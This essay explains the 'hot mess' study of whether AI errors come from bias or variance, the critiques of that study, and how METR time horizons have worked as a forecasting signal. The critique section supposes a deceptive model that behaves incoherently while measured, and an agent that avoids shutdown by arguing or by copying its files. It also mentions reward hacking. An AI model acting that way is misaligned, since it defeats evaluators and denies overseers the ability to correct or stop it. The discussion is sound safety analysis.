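Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from run to run. Here, incoherence means the share of the total error that comes from variance. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors all come from inconsistency scores 1.

Suppose an agent writes a program that has to pass one test, and the program passes with probability q. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, which here equals q. An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. The better agent scores as more "incoherent" because its few failures differ from what it usually does.

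The measure is more informative when there are several tests. Suppose two agents each pass half of all tests on average. One always passes the same half and scores 0 on the measure. The other passes each test half the time and scores 0.5. A harness that can check whether a program is correct would help the second agent a lot by letting it try again, but would not help the first.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because those questions also tended to be harder, the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were still clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate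 as the shorter ones.

This comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Wavering between answers may make a model reason for longer. A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

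The researchers infer from these results that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an important exception for models trained towards a badly specified objective, because greater ability will bring such models closer to that objective and bias will come to dominate their error. They therefore favour more research on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

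In the same study, averaging several answers from o4-mini was a partial remedy. It divided variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. For example, if squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.03 and its share of the error from 75% to 23%. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't take an action ten times and keep the average.

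### Is inconsistency the same as having no goal?

The most detailed criticism, forum user RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), argued that variance as a share of error has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, because almost all of its error is variance. Yet it would hardly ever go wrong, and its score would not rule out its being able to pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

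A commenter on the post added that unpredictable behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, chooses at random but is always trying to win. Similarly, an agent that wanted to avoid being switched off might argue in one run and copy its files in another, pursuing the same aim by different means. This matters most for the paper's open-ended safety questions, where Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers differed in content and had no right answer from which to calculate bias.

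Two other critiques are narrower. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion, because the main result only relates incoherence to how much models reason about a question. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

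Replying to RobertM, one author agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications, especially for superintelligence. The authors then revised their blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, not how many errors a model makes or how consistent its successful runs are.

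They defended the central inference, however, replying that a model secretly working towards its own goal would reach the same unwanted outcome repeatedly, which would show up as bias. If a model's errors are nearly all variance, any remaining bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies or over time. They called the relationship between model size and incoherence complex, but the one between task length and incoherence extremely robust. They also expect measured trends to predict the errors of far more capable systems better than thought experiments do.

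In an earlier exchange with a commenter, RobertM pointed out that a deceptive model could look friendly and "incoherent" while someone was measuring it. This possibility is central to the danger of hidden aims. The paper's tasks have known right answers and give a model little reason to reveal another goal, so low bias on them is evidence about those tasks, but much weaker evidence about a model that behaves differently when it has something to gain.

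The paper is more informative about the other dangers. An operation with dozens of dependent steps is hard for a system that can't retry and whose errors vary unpredictably from run to run.

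## How well has horizon length worked as a forecasting signal?

Time horizons can help forecast only dangers that need long coherence, such as a cyber operation with dozens of dependent steps. Even for those dangers, a useful signal has to change before the danger arrives, add information beyond general capability scores, and rarely give false alarms. Forecasters have predicted METR's trend fairly well, but the trend has been less useful for forecasting the dangers.

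A signal also has to move early enough for people to act. Suppose that a danger begins at a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If testers need six weeks to measure a model and publish the result, and governments need six months to respond, the warning has to come seven and a half months before the danger begins. Horizons grow about 4.2-fold in that time, so the warning threshold has to be 39 hours. Measured horizons could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, and allowing for that lowers the threshold to 17 hours, which public models have already passed. Lowering the threshold also increases the number of false alarms.

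### From training horizons to METR's trend

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One input was the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change had made the model better or worse. This is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but could be months for one that learns by running a business. In Cotra's calculation, the computing power needed for training grew in proportion to this length. She considered values from one second to about 30 years, so the choice could change the estimate by a factor of a billion.

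Cotra's horizon described how a model learns, but in 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a measure of what a finished system can do. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, is similar but much less demanding, because a model only has to succeed half the time on one collection of tasks.

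According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), a critical forum post, METR thought that an AI might need a horizon of tens of hours to substantially automate AI research, and a horizon of one month to cause catastrophic harm to society. The post also describes METR's trend as the main input to the timelines in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

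The group later built a model whose first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the model's original version used time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) this milestone requires.

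### How the target decides the date

Extrapolating a time horizon requires a starting point, a growth rate and a target. Going from METR's latest figure of 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month about nine months after November 2026, in early September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around early June 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

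| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two weeks of work) | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 167 hours (one month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |

For the one-month target, the slower growth rate delays the date by nine months. Raising the target from one month to three years delays it by 19 months at the faster rate and 36 months at the slower one.

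Nobody knows which target is right. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Dividing any target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one, even if AI progress hasn't changed.

Cotra gives a reason why the target might be short. Teams routinely divide projects that would take one person a year, although several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If very long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month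 project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

The growth rate may not stay constant either. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year target arrives after about 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on) add up to 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite within three years. Lifland and colleagues call the method "serviceable" but say it has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree strongly about whether growth is faster than exponential. They are also unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

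### How the forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year's end, and she raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had just scored about 12 hours, and it had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure them.

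| Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% success (likely range 15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at 50% success | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | 3 hours at 80% success | Reached in April |
| Todd, on the same panel | 6 hours at 80% success (range about 5 to 9) | On track in October |

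The January forecast now looks better than the correction. At the current rate, getting from 27 hours to 100 would take almost seven months, and only a few weeks of the year remain. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in November, and the old and new tasks may give different horizons for the same model. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies only about five hours in February, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Cotra had warned that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still seems to have changed her forecast a lot because of one noisy measurement.

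The panel results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts. Todd's own early forecasts were often too slow because he placed them halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend that began in 2024, and progress followed the faster trend.

Forecasters who expected sudden jumps have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which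 they later revised to about 75%.

Todd's title overstates the case, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on research engineering and very hard mathematics problems. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points, which would be a serious error in an early-warning system.

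The trend also did not predict AI's apparent success in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. Todd, who gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, while the best measured time horizon on software tasks was about a day. A short time horizon in one field is therefore weak evidence that AI can't complete a much longer project in another.

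### The November revision

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed most after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

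All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%.

Time horizons played little part in the revision, and none of the simple methods behind it extrapolates METR's time horizon. They extrapolate AI's judgement about which experiments to run, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and the speed-up that staff report. The group was already looking for alternatives in August, when it added two other ways of setting the requirements for an Automated Coder, based on revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI). These gave similar dates to the time-horizon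 method, which is mildly reassuring about horizons, though all three methods fed into the same model.

Coding uplift was the group's favourite signal. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI had doubled engineers' speed, that the extra speed (the speed-up multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the target to a 32-fold speed-up adds less than four months, so this forecast is much less sensitive to the choice of target than a horizon forecast is.

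But the starting point is far less certain. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought selection effects had lowered the result. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as fast on average. Starting from 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder to 33 months after August, and starting from 4 would bring it forward to 13 months.

METR's suggestion that tens of hours might be enough to substantially automate AI research has held up better. Its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic came within weeks of the 27-hour measurement. But a research team can work faster without being substantially automated. The prediction was also imprecise, since "tens of hours" could mean anything from about 10 hours to 100, a range of more than three doublings.

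### Is an hour a unit of difficulty?

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* disputes that the time a task takes measures its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The post also objects that METR's tasks all have goals that a program can check, so good results on them may exaggerate what AI can do on other tasks. It compares using these results to predict when AI could transform the world to using records of Stone Age canoeing to predict the first Moon landing.

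Commenters replied that a measure can suit AI even if it describes people badly, because AI has different limits. One compared the trend to scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's predictions as developers make it larger. Forecasters rely on scaling laws without fully understanding why they hold. The comparison is a good defence of extrapolating the time horizon itself, but it doesn't establish what a given horizon implies about AI's ability to do research or carry out cyber attacks. Another commenter considered the trend modest evidence, but thought it told us almost nothing about when those abilities would arrive.

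Recent evidence from real work mostly supports the critics on this point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

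Naam's extrapolated figures come from converting models' scores on a general capability index into time horizons, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. If horizons for real work grew as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If so, the delay is getting longer.

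The advances in mathematics fit the claim that AI improves fastest where a solution can be checked, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that checkable tasks reveal only trivial skills. The post had made an exception for some famous open problems.

### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and METR had published their topics. A developer that trained on similar problems could raise its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to. A few failures could also lower the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

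The post also suggested that METR's logistic curve made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that fitting a different curve still gave an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any overall curve and got wider error bars but a similar trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) also supports the growth rate. On its separate set of tasks, horizons doubled every 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon lengths differ much more than the growth rates. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours on these tasks, three times METR's figure.

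The METR employee explained that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores on the tasks rise in roughly a straight line. Converting those scores into hours therefore produces exponential growth. This answers the criticism that the trend depends on one curve, but it strengthens another criticism in the post, that overall accuracy is enough to reproduce the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon.

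This makes it doubtful that time horizons add much information to general capability scores. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of general ability at software tasks support this doubt, because they almost exactly match METR's horizons once rescaled. But horizons do add a unit that people understand. A forecaster can more easily think about what an AI with a one-month horizon could do than about what an AI with a score of 75% could do.

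### Measurements that arrive late

A warning signal matters most at the frontier, where METR's measurements have been least reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged set of tasks, then only a month old, as nearly saturated. At the current rate, even tasks four times as long as the best model's horizon would stay useful for only about seven months. Replacing them is expensive, since timing three people on one 167-hour task means paying for about 500 hours of work. It may also stop being worthwhile, because Greenblatt expects time horizons to lose most of their meaning once models can do month-long tasks 80% of the time.

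Publication adds further delay. On 9 November, METR (2026) released observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on 23 September, 47 days earlier. At the current growth rate, horizons increase by about a third in that time. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic and a test of how quickly the model could speed up the training of a small language model. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

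The public trend in horizon length is easy to examine, but it lags behind the models that developers use internally. Developers have more timely evidence, but most of it is not public, so outside forecasters may have no measurements of those models. METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly fills this gap because of its redactions.

### Would a film from a prompt change the forecast?

Forecasters also use long creative works as milestones. Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on whether, in 2028, an AI will be able to make a full, high-quality movie from a prompt, such as a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected AI to be able to write a bestselling book by about 2049.

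How much such an advance should change a forecast about agents depends on its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(advance if the claim is true) / P(advance if the claim is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance, or odds of 1, that a public model will have a one-month time horizon by September 2027. A developer then shows a coherent two-hour video. If such a video was 60% likely given that the claim is true and 50% likely given that it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to only 55%. If no video had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the probability would have fallen to 44%.

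A likelihood ratio close to 1 is reasonable when the advance comes from a technique that only helps video, such as keeping clean frames in the cache. LoL, which demonstrated 12-hour videos in January 2026, would have misled anyone who expected agents to improve as suddenly. Later videos made with the same technique add almost no evidence. Three independent advances, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 50% to 63%, but three uses of one technique are closer to a single piece of evidence.

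The likelihood ratio should be higher if the developer reports that a new training method made one model better at both long video and long tasks. If such a report is 60% likely when the claim is true and 20% likely when it is false, the ratio is 3, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Even then, most of the information would come from the result on long tasks.

A complete film could also be evidence about agents, depending on who did the work. At eight seconds per shot, a 120-minute film has 900 shots. If people designed a system to write a script, generate each shot and join the shots together, the film would mainly be evidence about video models and the people who built the system. If an ordinary agent received only the prompt and spent weeks writing, rejecting bad shots and revising the plot, it would have carried out a long project with many dependent steps. But such an agent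 would probably have completed similarly long software tasks earlier. The market's deadline also falls after both extrapolated dates for a one-month horizon, so the film could easily come too late to serve as a warning.

Long prose should be somewhat more informative than video, because the same language models write books and run agents. A model that kept a novel consistent without a harness to track its characters would show that it could use its own earlier work well. But a forecaster who already knew the model's general scores and time horizon would learn little more from the novel about its endurance as an agent. The novel's sales would be a particularly poor test, since they also depend on fashion and publicity.

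Video and prose are most useful for forecasting when there is no better evidence. If a developer releases a long film or novel made by a new model but no results from testing it as an agent, the work may be the first public sign of what the model can do. Once testers have measured the model on long tasks, the film or novel should add little further evidence.
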